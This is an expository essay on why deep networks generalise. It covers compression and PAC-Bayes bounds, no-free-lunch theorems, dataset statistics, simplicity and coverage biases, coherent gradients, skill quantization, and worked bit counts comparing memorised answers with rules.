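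The description can shrink a great deal. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, who proved with at least 95% confidence that a model with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. In the formula for perfect fits, a limit of 16.6% from 50,000 examples corresponds to a description of about 12,000 bits, or 1.5 kilobytes, compared with 166,000 bits for the stored labels.

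Lotfi and colleagues used a refinement called a PAC-Bayes bound, which covers a whole distribution $Q$ of functions. It replaces $\ln(1/P(h))$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$, a measure of how far $Q$ is from the weights chosen in advance. If 1,000 functions of equal weight do the job equally well, we can spread $Q$ evenly over them. We then don't need the roughly 10 bits it would take to single one out, so the limit is lower.

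Zhang and colleagues held that any explanation of generalisation must distinguish true labels from random ones. Capacity fails this test because it is the same in both cases, but Wilson argues that these bounds pass it. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy had already computed PAC-Bayes bounds for networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their bounds were informative for the true labels but too loose to guarantee anything for the random ones.

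Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that the bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data happen to be compressible under the weights chosen in advance. Whether they are compressible depends on the learning problem. Lotfi and colleagues attribute this compressibility to the "tremendous amount of structure" in real datasets, which is the assumption in dispute.

The Occam bound covers single functions, so the claim that no theorem does is too strong if it is meant to exclude this bound. Once someone has compressed a trained network into a small file, the bound holds without any assumption that the world is simple. It doesn't explain why there is a small file that sorts photographs correctly when no such file exists for random labels. It also doesn't single out simplicity, because it would hold in the same way for any other weighting of the functions.

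The reply has a further weakness when labels are noisy. Suppose a 200-bit rule gives each example one of two labels, and random noise then flips 10% of the labels. The rule alone has a training error of about 10%, so with 10,000 examples Wilson's formula limits its true error to about 18.5%. A network that fits every label must also encode which ones were flipped, and that takes at least about 4,700 bits in any language fixed in advance. The limit for this network is about 34%, even if encoding the flips changes its predictions only on the training examples and its true error is close to 10%.

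The bound therefore favours leaving the noise unfitted. Sterkenburg and colleagues make a related observation about Wilson's theorem, which they say is essentially structural risk minimisation with weights based on Kolmogorov complexity. The theorem supports accepting a worse fit to the training data in exchange for simplicity, but a network with zero training error has not given up any fit.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

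David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem shows why a learner has to make some assumption about the data. Averaged over all possible ways of giving inputs one of two labels, every learner is exactly 50% accurate on the examples it has not seen.

This is easy to check with Boolean functions of seven inputs. Suppose a learner sees 100 of the 128 rows of the truth table. Then $2^{28}$ functions, about 268 million, agree with all of those rows. On each of the 28 unseen rows, half of these functions output 0 and half output 1, so any prediction is right for exactly half of them. Averaged over these functions, a learner that always picks the shortest program that fits therefore gets 50% of the unseen rows right, the same as one that always picks the longest.

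A second version, from a textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, is about individual tasks rather than an average. For every learner, there is some task on which it will probably do badly, although another learner would do perfectly.

None of this contradicts the Occam bound, which still holds when the labels are random. At most $2^{200}$ functions can have a weight of $2^{-200}$ or more, and each one fits 10,000 random binary labels with probability $2^{-10{,}000}$, so the chance that any of them fits is at most $2^{-9{,}800}$. Any function that does fit the data will almost certainly have too small a weight for the bound to give a useful guarantee.

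Goldblum and colleagues prove a version that puts compression at the centre. They measure a classifier $p$ by its cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln$ of the probability it gives to the correct label. Guessing evenly among $C$ labels scores $\ln C$, and lower is better. For $n$ examples with random labels, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier satisfies

$$\mathrm{CE}(p) \ge \ln C - \frac{\ln 2}{n}\left(K(p) + 2\log_2 K(p) + \log\tfrac{1}{\delta} + c\right)$$

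where $c$ is a small constant that depends on the language. A classifier with a description of 1,000 bits can therefore improve on guessing by only about 0.007 over 100,000 random labels, even though those are the labels it was allowed to fit. With ten labels, guessing scores 2.303, so this is almost nothing.

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that Wolpert's average is the wrong one for practical purposes, because almost all possible labellings are incompressible, whereas the ones people care about can be compressed. They showed that real labels can be compressed by using trained networks as compressors. A network that gives high probability to the correct labels makes it possible to store them in fewer bits, but this only counts as compression if the saving exceeds the combined size of the compressed network and the code that unpacks it. It did for CIFAR-10 and most of the tabular datasets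 they tried, so those labels are almost certainly not random.

A learner for real problems therefore doesn't have to do well on average over all labellings. It still has to favour the right ones among the compressible labellings, and the theorem doesn't help with that. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that this problem affects the classical guarantees less. With a small class of functions, training error is a reliable guide to true error on every task, even when the class contains no good function for that task. An explanation that depends on a preference for simple functions works only if that preference suits the task.

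### Where the missing assumption could come from

The boldest option is to assume that the world itself is simple. Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher of physics, proposes as a basic principle of induction that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. He accepts that nothing more fundamental can justify this principle. Sterkenburg and colleagues find it of little use for explaining deep learning. The success of neural networks may be evidence that the world is simple, but explaining that success by the world's simplicity requires independent grounds for believing the world is simple.

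Goldblum and colleagues offer some evidence that useful structure is at least widespread. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks on the images. These networks suit photographs, where neighbouring pixels are related, but neighbouring columns in a table usually aren't. The networks still predicted well, and compression bounds accounted for most of their accuracy on new data. So part of why these networks work is not specific to pictures. This makes a general preference for compressible functions more plausible, but it doesn't explain why that preference helps in so many subjects.

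Another possibility is that people make the data simple. Someone decides what to photograph, how to crop it, which categories to use and which unclear cases to throw out. CIFAR-10 has a class for frogs because people already find frogs easy to tell from trucks. Collecting and sorting only have to leave patterns that a learner can find by trying very many of them. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that no one needs to put patterns in by hand, since the networks receive raw pixel values. This explains more in some subjects than in others. For text from the internet, developers do little more than gather what others have written, so most of the structure must come from the language itself.

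The most cautious option is to defend the assumption one domain at a time. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, do this for image classification. They object that classical learning theory allows the data to follow any probability distribution at all, including ones that no learner could handle, when photographs follow very particular ones. They describe several regularities:

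- Nearby pixels usually have similar brightness, with abrupt changes at the edges of objects.
- The statistics look much the same at different magnifications. When Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park, they found that the variation in contrast at spatial frequency $k$ followed a power law, $A/k^{2-\eta}$, with constant $A$ and $\eta$.
- Few pictures fall between two categories, such as cat and dog, so most examples lie far from the boundary that the classifier has to find.

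Functions with a low norm mostly change gradually, and so does the brightness of an image, except at edges. Batterman and Woodward suggest that this match is why a bias towards low norm works for photographs. If this conjecture is right, networks should do worse on data without these regularities. Tabular data lacks them, and standard networks do often perform worse than decision trees on it.

Batterman and Woodward use the random-label experiment to answer the possible objection that this only redescribes a restriction on the functions a network can learn. Whether the labels are true or random, the network's bias is the same and presumably leads it to the lowest norm it can reach. On true labels that norm is low and the network generalises, while on random labels it stays comparatively high and the network fails on new data. The difference must therefore come from the data. Batterman and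 Woodward also deny that any single ranking of functions by simplicity could predict successful generalisation for every kind of data.

Goldblum's networks did well on tabular data compared with guessing, while Batterman and Woodward cite networks that did badly compared with decision trees. These results are compatible because a network can do far better than guessing when the labels are compressible, yet still lose to a decision tree whose bias suits tables better.

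### Tasks where the usual bias is not the best one

If the right bias depends on the domain, we should be able to improve a network by changing its bias to suit the task. Teney, Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) by changing the activation function, the fixed curve that each neuron applies to its total input. Previous work had traced much of the simplicity bias of ordinary networks to the standard choice, ReLU, the bent line introduced earlier.

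They let the data determine the curve. Each curve was made of straight segments between about 50 adjustable points. In an inner loop, they trained a network from new random weights with the curve held fixed. In an outer loop, they adjusted the curve to improve the network's performance on held-out data. They used a new random split of the data each time so that the curve wouldn't suit only one network. They measured the complexity of a trained network by its total variation, which is how much the output moves up and down along a straight line from one training example to another.

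On four standard image datasets, including CIFAR-10, the learned curves improved accuracy only slightly or not at all. When the search started from ReLU, it ended at a smoother version that closely resembles GELU, which engineers already use. ReLU is therefore close to the best choice for classifying images, at least among curves like it.

The results were different when Teney and colleagues trained networks to output the class of the same images as a single number, a regression task. The network must then give an image of a 4 a number between those for a 3 and a 5, although the shape of a 4 is not halfway between the other two. The learned curves clearly helped on this task. More complex networks were also more accurate, which was not true for classification.

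Results on tabular data were mixed. On 16 real datasets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than boosted decision trees, but using learned curves closed the gap. Giving each column its own learned curve worked best, sometimes better than the trees. These networks had sharp thresholds on individual columns, as decision trees do. The best level of complexity varied by dataset. On a credit card default dataset, low complexity was best and ReLU did quite well, while on others the most accurate networks were much more complex.

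The largest gains were on arithmetic of the kind used to study grokking. For addition modulo 27, a network with a learned curve reached high accuracy on new examples about ten times faster than one with ReLU, and the long delay almost disappeared. Teney and colleagues also learned one curve for 22 such tasks together. They scored each task by accuracy or speed of learning, as a percentage of the best result for that task. The shared curve averaged 61.5%, against 19.9% for ReLU. Curves learned for one task and tried on all 22 averaged 54.0%, so what helps on one of these tasks often helps on the others. However, some networks with learned curves became less accurate on new examples when trained for longer, which did not happen with ReLU.

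Teney and colleagues used small, fully connected networks, and they accept that the usual bias works well on average. They also found that some networks with equal total variation differed in accuracy on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, so the curves changed something besides complexity as measured by total variation.

The results are strong evidence against a universal preference for functions that vary little, but much weaker evidence against a preference for short descriptions. Addition modulo 27 has high total variation because the answer drops from 26 to 0 whenever the sum wraps round, yet a program for it takes one line. The curves that Teney and colleagues learned for modular addition look like sine waves, which repeat just as the sums do. A rule such as "refuse the loan if income is below a threshold" is also short, although its output jumps. In such cases the new curve may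 have worked by making a function with a short program easy for the network to express. The network would then still be biased towards simple functions, but by a measure of simplicity that suits the task.

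## Coverage: why training may favour circuits that serve many examples

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, proposed the generality bias described earlier. In his account, each training example pushes the weights towards circuits that predict it, so circuits with high coverage are strengthened more often. Shallow circuits tend to form first because they are simpler to form, but training maintains them less well, and general circuits gradually replace them. Pope thought this was probably true, but he had not confirmed it by experiment.

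### Two attention heads or one

In Pope's toy case, a network has to memorise that input $x_1$ goes with output $y_1$ and $x_2$ with $y_2$. It can use two attention heads, one that writes $y_1$ when it detects $x_1$ and one that writes $y_2$ when it detects $x_2$. Alternatively, it can use a single head that detects either input and writes the matching output.

Both arrangements fit the data perfectly. But SGD reinforces each separate head only when it processes that head's input, and it reinforces the combined head when it processes either input. Pope expects SGD to favour the combined head because SGD reinforces it twice as often as either separate head.

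Pope deliberately chose two arrangements that memorise, so the combined head contains no rule. He says both arrangements would probably fail completely on new inputs. He links coverage to generalisation by suggesting that a circuit can memorise only so many examples, and that beyond this limit it can fit more correct answers only by modelling how the data arose.

A network could learn partial rules after memorising examples and before learning a general rule. For addition modulo 97, a circuit that adds the two numbers but never wraps round at 97 is right for 4,753 of the 9,409 pairs, including pairs not in the training set. Several such circuits could each cover part of the table before one circuit replaces them. Pope regarded this step as more speculative than the argument about reinforcement.

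The argument about reinforcement is also incomplete, because putting both pairs in one head doubles the push only if the two examples move the same weights in the same direction. The network represents each input as a list of numbers called an embedding. If the embeddings of $x_1$ and $x_2$ have nothing in common, training on $x_1$ may change one set of weights in the head and training on $x_2$ another. The combined head then holds two separate memorised entries, each pushed by only one example. The reinforcement from SGD depends on how much the examples' gradients overlap, which coverage indicates only roughly.

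### How memorised entries wear away

A network that learns one task and then trains on another often forgets how to do the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Pope applies this to single examples. While SGD trains on other examples, its updates can damage the circuit that memorised $x_1$, and only training on $x_1$ can repair it. In the division task, the other 4,655 training examples can all damage that circuit, whereas any training example can repair a circuit that performs the division.

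The damage also depends on overlap. If no other example uses the weights that store $x_1$, training on other examples doesn't change them. This is rarely the case in real attention heads, because a head's attention always sums to one, so it writes something on every input. Where that output is wrong for other examples, training on them pushes against it.

Weight decay wears circuits down even without interference. It removes the same fraction of every weight, so any advantage for general circuits has to come from how fast training replaces the loss. Suppose each of $m$ examples has a private weight $a$ that only it uses, and all of them also use one shared weight $c$. The output for each example is $a + c$, the target is 1, and the remaining error is $r = 1 - a - c$. With step size $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, one step of training on the average squared error gives

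$$a \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,a + \eta\,\frac{r}{m}, \qquad c \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,c + \eta\, r$$

If the network has already memorised everything, then $a = 1$, $c = 0$ and the error is zero. Without weight decay, the weights stay there, because examples with no error produce no gradient. Weight decay shrinks $a$ slightly below 1, which creates an error, and the gradient from that error is $m$ times as large for the shared weight as for each private weight. The weights settle where $c = ma$, so with 1,000 examples the shared weight ends up 1,000 times as large as each private one.

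Pope suspects that much of the value of weight decay comes from this effect, and that the randomness of small batches also helps to break up shallow circuits. The benefit of weight decay in the grokking experiments fits this explanation. But anyone who thinks that small weights mean simple functions would predict the same benefit, so the result doesn't favour Pope's explanation over theirs.

Pope proposed two tests. The first was to measure how many outputs each neuron influences and check whether a few neurons come to influence most outputs. The second was to delete the most influential neurons at different stages of training and check whether this does more damage later in training. He pointed out that both tests could show general circuits replacing shallow ones without showing that coverage was the reason.

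### Coherent gradients

In *Coherent Gradients* (2020), Satrajit Chatterjee, then at Google, developed a similar idea that makes the role of overlapping gradients explicit. The argument starts from the claim that similar examples have similar gradients. SGD adds the gradients up, so the total is strongest in the directions that many examples share. The weights move in proportion to the total, and training therefore favours changes that help many examples at once.

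With two examples, suppose each gradient has a private part, $p_1$ or $p_2$, and a shared part $s$ of about the same size. The total is

$$(p_1 + s) + (p_2 + s) = p_1 + 2s + p_2$$

so the shared direction gets twice the push of either private one.

A small worked example comes from Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*. A linear model has six inputs and six weights, and all the weights start at zero. Each of the four training examples has one input that no other example uses, and all four use the sixth input. While the error is the same for all of them, they push the weights in these proportions:

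| Example | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ | $w_4$ | $w_5$ | $w_6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |

The shared weight grows four times as fast as each private weight. When the model fits all four examples, the shared weight has reached 0.8 and the four private weights 0.2 each. A fifth example, kept out of training, uses the fifth input and the shared sixth input, so the model gets 80% of the way to the right answer. Setting the four private weights to 1 and the shared weight to 0 would fit the training data just as well, but the output for the fifth example would be zero. If the sixth input is missing from the data, the training examples have no weight in common, and gradient descent ends up with exactly this memorised solution.

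The solution with the shared weight also has the lowest weight norm of any that fits the data, with a squared norm of 0.8 compared with 4 for the memorised one. Chatterjee and Zielinski still prefer the explanation based on gradients, because it also applies to deep networks, where gradient descent doesn't always find the solution with the lowest norm.

Depth can make the advantage much larger. Suppose the model multiplies each input by two weights instead of one, and all the weights start at 0.01. The gradient of each weight is proportional to the other weight in its pair, so larger pairs grow faster. If the steps are very small, the shared input ends up contributing about 0.999 of each training output and the private input about 0.001.

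Chatterjee gives a different argument from Pope's for why shared directions generalise, based on algorithmic stability. A learner is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes the result. Stable learners generalise well because each example has little effect on the result, so the learner treats it much the same whether or not it was in the training set. If we remove one of the four examples, the other three still push the shared weight in the same direction, but nothing pushes the removed example's private weight.

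High coverage alone doesn't guarantee stability. Chatterjee and Zielinski show this with a network that has two hidden neurons, one that receives the shared input and one that receives only the private inputs. The second neuron can only memorise. Yet all four training examples push its output weight in the same direction, as they do for the first neuron, so we couldn't tell which neuron generalises from the pushes on these two weights alone.

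In training, the neuron with the shared input usually becomes dominant, even when its output weight starts at 0.01 and the memorising neuron's starts at 0.2. If the memorising neuron has a large enough head start, though, it stays dominant and the network generalises badly.

### Tests with noisy data

Chatterjee tested the idea on the handwritten digits of MNIST by randomising training labels, since wrong labels should make gradients agree less. He trained a network with one hidden layer on five versions of the data, with between 0% and 100% of the labels randomised. The network eventually fitted every version perfectly, but took longer when more labels were random. Within each partly randomised version, it learned the correctly labelled images faster than the wrongly labelled ones.

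The hypothesis predicts this result, but many other accounts also predict that wrong labels take longer to learn. Chatterjee looked for more direct evidence in the gradients. With 75% noise, he compared how much the average correctly labelled image and the average wrongly labelled one contributed to the first few steps of training. He sampled only 400 images and 600 weights, and described the difference as somewhat significant "but not overwhelmingly so".

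A stronger test changes SGD itself. For each weight, Chatterjee took the gradients from the 100 images in a batch and clipped the most extreme values at both ends, replacing them with the next most extreme ones. A gradient that is large for only one or two images then has little effect on the weight. When he clipped at least the two highest and two lowest values, training accuracy never rose above the share of correct labels. With 25% noise, that share is 77.5%, because some random labels are right by chance. The network could no longer memorise the wrong labels, but at high levels of clipping it also became worse at fitting the correct ones.

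Chatterjee and Zielinski extended the test to ResNet-50, a large image network, trained on ImageNet. Clipping individual gradients takes too much computation at that scale, so they computed the average gradient for each of three groups of 256 images and used the median of the three averages for each weight. They compared this with ordinary averaging of the same three groups. In some runs they also replaced training images with random noise.

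| Training pictures replaced by noise | Accuracy gap, average | Accuracy gap, median |
|---|---|---|
| none | 47.15 points | 43.34 points |
| half | 77.13 points | 25.90 points |

The gap is training accuracy minus accuracy on new pictures. When half the pictures were replaced with noise, the median version learned the real pictures well but did not learn the noise, while ordinary averaging learned both. When every picture was noise, the median version learned nothing.

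As expected, the median prevents memorisation, because it removes the pushes needed to memorise a single example. The network can still learn the real pictures, which is more informative because it means their gradients must have enough in common to survive the median. But on the original ImageNet, the median narrowed the gap by less than four points, and part of this came from slightly lower training accuracy. Most of the gap on real pictures therefore has another cause, or comes from directions that the median of three groups doesn't remove.

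The method may also remove patterns worth learning. The gradients for a rare but genuine pattern, such as an unusual breed of dog, come from only a few examples, as they do for a memorised error, so suppressing minority gradients can't separate the two.

### Measuring how many examples help each other

To measure the overlap directly, Chatterjee and Zielinski compare the squared length of the average gradient with the average squared length of the individual gradients. For $m$ examples with gradients $g_1, \dots, g_m$ and average $\bar g$,

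$$H = m\,\frac{\lVert \bar g \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \lVert g_i \rVert^2}$$

This is roughly the number of examples, including itself, that each example helps at one step. It is 1 if the gradients are all at right angles and $m$ if they are identical. In the example with six inputs it is 2.5, because each example fully helps itself and half-helps the other three.

They measured $H$ on 50,000 ImageNet pictures while training ResNet-50. On real pictures it peaked at about 40 and stayed around 20 while the network was doing most of its learning. On random noise it usually stayed below 5.

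The result was less clear for AlexNet, an older image network. $H$ reached 40 even on noise, though its peak on real pictures was more than twice as high. Chatterjee and Zielinski broke $H$ down by layer and found that the gradients for noise pictures were almost at right angles in the first layer but pointed in similar directions in the later layers. They concluded that the first layer did the memorising and that an average over the whole network hides this. The explanation is reasonable, but they looked at the layers only after the overall measure had failed to show a clear difference. The same idea could also help explain Attri and Guth's finding that networks learn randomly labelled pictures in fewer passes when there are more of them, since unrelated examples can share the later layers.

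Chatterjee and Zielinski also proved an upper limit on the gap between training loss and loss on new data. The limit depends on overlap through a factor of $\sqrt{2(1-H/m)}$. With $m = 50{,}000$, this factor is 1.4136 when $H$ is 40 and 1.4141 when $H$ is 5, a difference of less than 0.04%. The theorem therefore can't account for the difference between real pictures and noise. They call the limit extremely loose and useful only as a qualitative guide.

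To study why networks learn some pictures early, Chatterjee and Zielinski collected 500,000 ImageNet pictures that ResNet-50 reliably learns early and 500,000 that it learns late. The early pictures had higher overlap as a group, but when they trained the network on one picture at a time, it needed about the same number of steps for both kinds. How easy a picture is to learn evidently depends at least partly on its relation to the other pictures.

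*Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) quotes Chatterjee and Zielinski's earlier conclusion that the connection between aligned gradients and generalisation "is complicated". Their 2022 evidence is also limited to image data, and they list language, speech and transformers as open questions.

### Skills in order of use

If more frequent reinforcement speeds up learning, a network should learn common skills before rare ones. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, build a theory on this. They suppose that what a network learns comes in separate pieces, which they call quanta, and that each piece is either learned or not. The network learns the most useful pieces first. They also assume that use follows a power law, so that the share of examples that need the $k$-th skill is

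$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

If every skill reduces the loss equally on the examples that need it, the loss that remains after a model has learned the first $n$ skills comes from the later ones. Their shares add up to a total proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. This would explain why the average loss of large models falls smoothly as they grow, even if they learn each skill suddenly.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network has to compute the parity of three particular bits out of 100, and extra bits in the input indicate which subtask applies. With $\alpha$ set to 0.4, the tenth subtask is about 25 times rarer than the first, and the hundredth about 630 times rarer. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The loss on each subtask stayed level for a while and then dropped, but the average loss over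 all subtasks fell smoothly.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) that a small model predicted well and grouped together those with similar gradients. If similar gradients mean that the model uses the same skill, the sizes of the groups should follow the power law. The theory predicted a slope of about −1.08 and they measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. On most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes. Each of those tokens may need several skills, or the skills may not be separate pieces. Michaud and colleagues say the assumption that skills are separate is probably their riskiest.

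How often a skill is used is close to the coverage of the circuit that performs it, so the results support the claim that circuits that serve more examples form sooner. But each subtask in this dataset needs its own circuit, and no circuit can replace another. The results therefore don't test Pope's further claim that a general circuit displaces shallow circuits that already handle the same examples.

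Later work shows that the effect of frequency depends on the training method. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Adam to train a network on two parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. Adam is a common alternative to plain SGD that adjusts each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn.

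They explain this with a simple model in which tasks compete for the network's weights. If $u_i$ is how much of task $i$ remains to be learned and $p_i$ is its frequency, then

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{p_i u_i}{\sum_j p_j u_j + N_0}$$

where $\eta$ sets the overall speed and $N_0$ stands for wasted effort. At first the common task takes almost the whole share. As it nears completion its $u_i$ approaches zero, and the rare task gets nearly everything. If the tasks differ greatly in frequency and little effort is wasted, each takes about one unit of time, so the rare task finishes after two. With plain SGD, in their simplified setting, the tasks don't compete in this way and learning time grows roughly as $1/p$.

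A similar adjustment can cancel the advantage of shared gradients. Suppose we train the model with six inputs on all four examples at once, but move every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of its average gradient to set the direction. The shared and private weights then grow at the same speed, and each reaches 0.5. The output for the fifth example falls from 0.8 to 0.5. If we instead train on one example at a time, the shared weight moves at every step and each private weight at only one step in four, so the shared weight regains its lead. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, Adam lies between plain SGD and this sign-only method. Engineers usually train language models with Adam or a similar optimiser, so results for plain SGD may overstate the effect of coverage in those models. Chatterjee and Zielinski left Adam for future work.

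The order in which a network learns skills also depends on more than their frequency. Michaud and colleagues treated skills as independent but suggested that some may depend on others. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) considers whether a skill's usefulness depends on which other skills are present, just as one mutation's effect can depend on other mutations. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites several later studies of how skills depend on each other. In language models saved at different points in training, the parts of a task appear before the task that combines them. Training on a broad range of data can also supply the skills that a narrow task requires. Another cited study, from 2026, split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found sudden improvements that the average had hidden.

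The coverage of a circuit can therefore change while its weights stay the same. A circuit that combines two intermediate results gives no right answers until other circuits compute those results, but afterwards it may serve thousands of examples. Even if examples would often reinforce the finished circuit, training may be unable to build it.

### Is there a barrier between circuits?

A critic of Pope's hypothesis objected that SGD may be unable to get from shallow circuits to a general one. A piece of metal usually consists of many small crystals, although a single large one would have lower energy. The crystals don't merge in any reasonable time because atoms would first have to leave their places, which takes energy. Similarly, removing shallow circuits would raise the network's error, because they contribute to its accuracy. If the error has to rise before it can fall, SGD may keep the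 shallow circuits.

The critic's other example came from chip design. A circuit can multiply two numbers with a long chain of adders. Karatsuba's method is quicker for large numbers because it breaks them into parts and needs fewer multiplications. Both give the same answers, but the critic could not see how to turn one design into the other by small changes without making it work worse along the way.

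A supporter replied that SGD rarely gets stuck in large networks because they have so many weights. It gets stuck only where no small change in any direction lowers the loss. If each of 1,000 directions independently had an even chance of leading upwards, the chance that all of them did would be one in $2^{1000}$. So there should nearly always be a direction that weakens the shallow circuits and strengthens the general one without harming the output.

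The supporter also described such a path. Suppose the network contains both a shallow solution $A$ and a general solution $B$, and its output is a mixture of the two:

$$f(x) = a\,A(x) + (1-a)\,B(x)$$

Training can then lower $a$ from 1 to 0. For standard losses, such as squared error, the mixture's loss is never higher than the same weighted average of the losses of $A$ and $B$, so if both solutions fit the training data, there is no barrier along the path.

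But the critic pointed out that $B$ has to exist already, because this path only prunes a network that contains both solutions. The supporter agreed that two complete methods of multiplication were unlikely to appear side by side by chance. The statistical argument is also weaker after training, because the weights have adapted to each other and the directions are no longer independent. Having millions of possible changes doesn't help if an improvement requires many of them at once. In a memory chip, for example, changing any single connection makes the chip worse, although adding a whole row of cells and removing a column might improve it.

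Much therefore depends on whether a half-built general circuit is already useful. In the model with six inputs it is, because every increase in the shared weight moves all the outputs closer to their targets until the error is gone. Parity is much less favourable, because part of the rule is no help. The networks of Michaud and colleagues still learned many three-bit parities after a period of little visible progress, but they started from random weights and did not have to replace a working memorised solution.

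Grokking is closer to the case in dispute. In the division task, the network went from a memorised table to the rule, so any barrier between them was low enough for training to cross. It did not do so on $x^3 + xy^2 + y$, which could be because of a barrier or because the general circuit is hard to build from any starting point.

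## Why a general circuit tends to be simple

Pope thought that generality bias and simplicity bias might be closely related because, all else being equal, a general circuit is more likely to be simple. He did not argue for this in detail, but a natural argument starts from the capacity needed to store answers.

A circuit can get many examples right by storing each answer or by computing the answers with a rule. Stored answers take up more space as their number grows, while a rule takes up the same space however many cases it covers. So if the data follow a rule, the rule takes up less space than the list once the number of cases passes some threshold. A circuit that covers far more cases than that is likely to contain the rule, because the list would take up too much space.

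### The count for addition modulo 113

Addition modulo 113 is the same kind of task as the modular division used to study grokking. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers. Each answer is one of 113 values, so it takes $\log_2 113$, or about 6.8 bits, to store. A training set with 30% of the pairs has 3,831 answers, which take about 26,000 bits. Suppose a program for the rule takes 200 bits, though the true length depends on the programming language.

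| Pairs covered | List of answers | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 bits | 200 bits |
| 10 | 68 bits | 200 bits |
| 30 | 205 bits | 200 bits |
| 1,000 | 6,820 bits | 200 bits |
| 3,831 (training set) | about 26,000 bits | 200 bits |
| 12,769 (all pairs) | about 87,000 bits | 200 bits |

The rule takes fewer bits than a list of the pairs once there are at least 30 pairs, which is less than 1% of the training set. The exact length of the rule matters little. A 2,000-bit rule would be shorter than the list from 294 pairs on, and a list of the whole training set would be shorter than the rule only if the rule took more than 26,000 bits.

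This shows that a short circuit with full coverage exists, but not that every circuit with full coverage is short. Pope's combined attention head, which stores two memorised answers in one place, could in principle be extended to all 3,831. It would then have the same coverage as the rule but be about 130 times as long.

To get from "general" to "simple", the argument also needs a limit on space. A circuit with room for 5,000 bits can store at most 733 separate answers. If it gets all 3,831 right, it must be using some regularity in them. Pope relied on a limit like this when he suggested that a circuit can memorise only so many examples. (Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist who denies that simplicity causes generalisation, also traces the correlation between the two to limited space.)

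Real networks may not face such a limit. The network in the division task had room for all its training answers, since it memorised them before it learned the rule. Something else must then lead it to use less of its capacity. Weight decay is one candidate because it penalises every nonzero weight. Another possibility is that a single circuit runs out of room long before the whole network does.

### Simpler than the list, but not than one entry

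The argument supports the claim that a general circuit is simpler than the whole collection of shallow circuits it replaces. It does not support the claim that the general circuit is simpler than each of them, which is usually false.

A shallow circuit that memorises one entry in the modular addition table takes about 20 bits, with about 13.6 to identify one pair out of 12,769 and 6.8 to give the answer. The 200-bit rule is ten times as long, but memorising 3,831 entries takes about 78,000 bits, nearly 400 times as many as the rule.

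The two hand-built parity networks described earlier follow the same pattern in squared weight norm. Each of the lookup network's 64 neurons adds 19 on average, while the whole zigzag network has a squared norm of 241. That is more than any one lookup neuron adds but far less than all 64 add together. The zigzag network begins to have the smaller norm at about 13 rows.

This helps to settle a disagreement about Pope's hypothesis. Pope thought memorisation was easy for a network because each entry needs only one key and one value. Another researcher replied that a memorised table is still a complicated program that uses many weights. Both are right, because Pope was describing a single entry and the other researcher was describing the whole table.

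It also explains how shallow circuits can form first even if training favours simplicity. SGD changes the weights in small steps and does not compare a finished rule with a finished table. Early in training, it may be able to find a 20-bit entry that fixes one answer but not a 200-bit rule. The rule saves bits only once it can replace many entries.

When two circuits are both rules, the more general one can be longer. The partial rule mentioned earlier, which adds the two numbers but never wraps round, is right for about half of the pairs. To cover the rest, it needs an extra step that subtracts 113 when the sum is 113 or more. The full rule therefore covers about twice as many pairs but is slightly longer. Higher coverage goes with greater simplicity only when we compare a rule with a list that covers the same cases.

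### Labels without a rule, and rules with exceptions

Random labels follow no rule that a circuit could contain. If we replaced the 3,831 training answers with random ones, fewer than one set of answers in $2^{1000}$ would have a program even 1,000 bits shorter than the list. Any circuit that gets them all right is therefore general, in the sense of high coverage, but about as complicated as a circuit can be for that number of examples.

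Many tasks fall between random labels and a one-line rule. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 100 of the 128 rows in the truth tables of seven-input Boolean functions. They discarded every learned function whose Lempel–Ziv complexity exceeded a set limit. When the limit was lower than the target function's complexity, usually no remaining function fitted all 100 rows. Error on the other 28 rows was lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity. A general circuit has to cover every case, so it can be only about as simple as the task itself.

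The English past tense, with its rule and its memorised exceptions, is another of these cases. Assume for illustration that there are 5,000 verbs, of which 200 are irregular, that storing a past-tense form takes 20 bits, and that the rule "add -ed" takes 100 bits. A list of every form takes 100,000 bits. The rule covers 96% of the verbs, and each exception takes about 32 bits, 12 to identify the verb and 20 for its form, so the rule and the exceptions together take about 6,500 bits. This is far less than the full list, but covering the last 4% of verbs takes about 64 times as many bits as covering the first 96%. The circuit that covers the most verbs is therefore not the simplest one, and its extra coverage comes entirely from memorisation.

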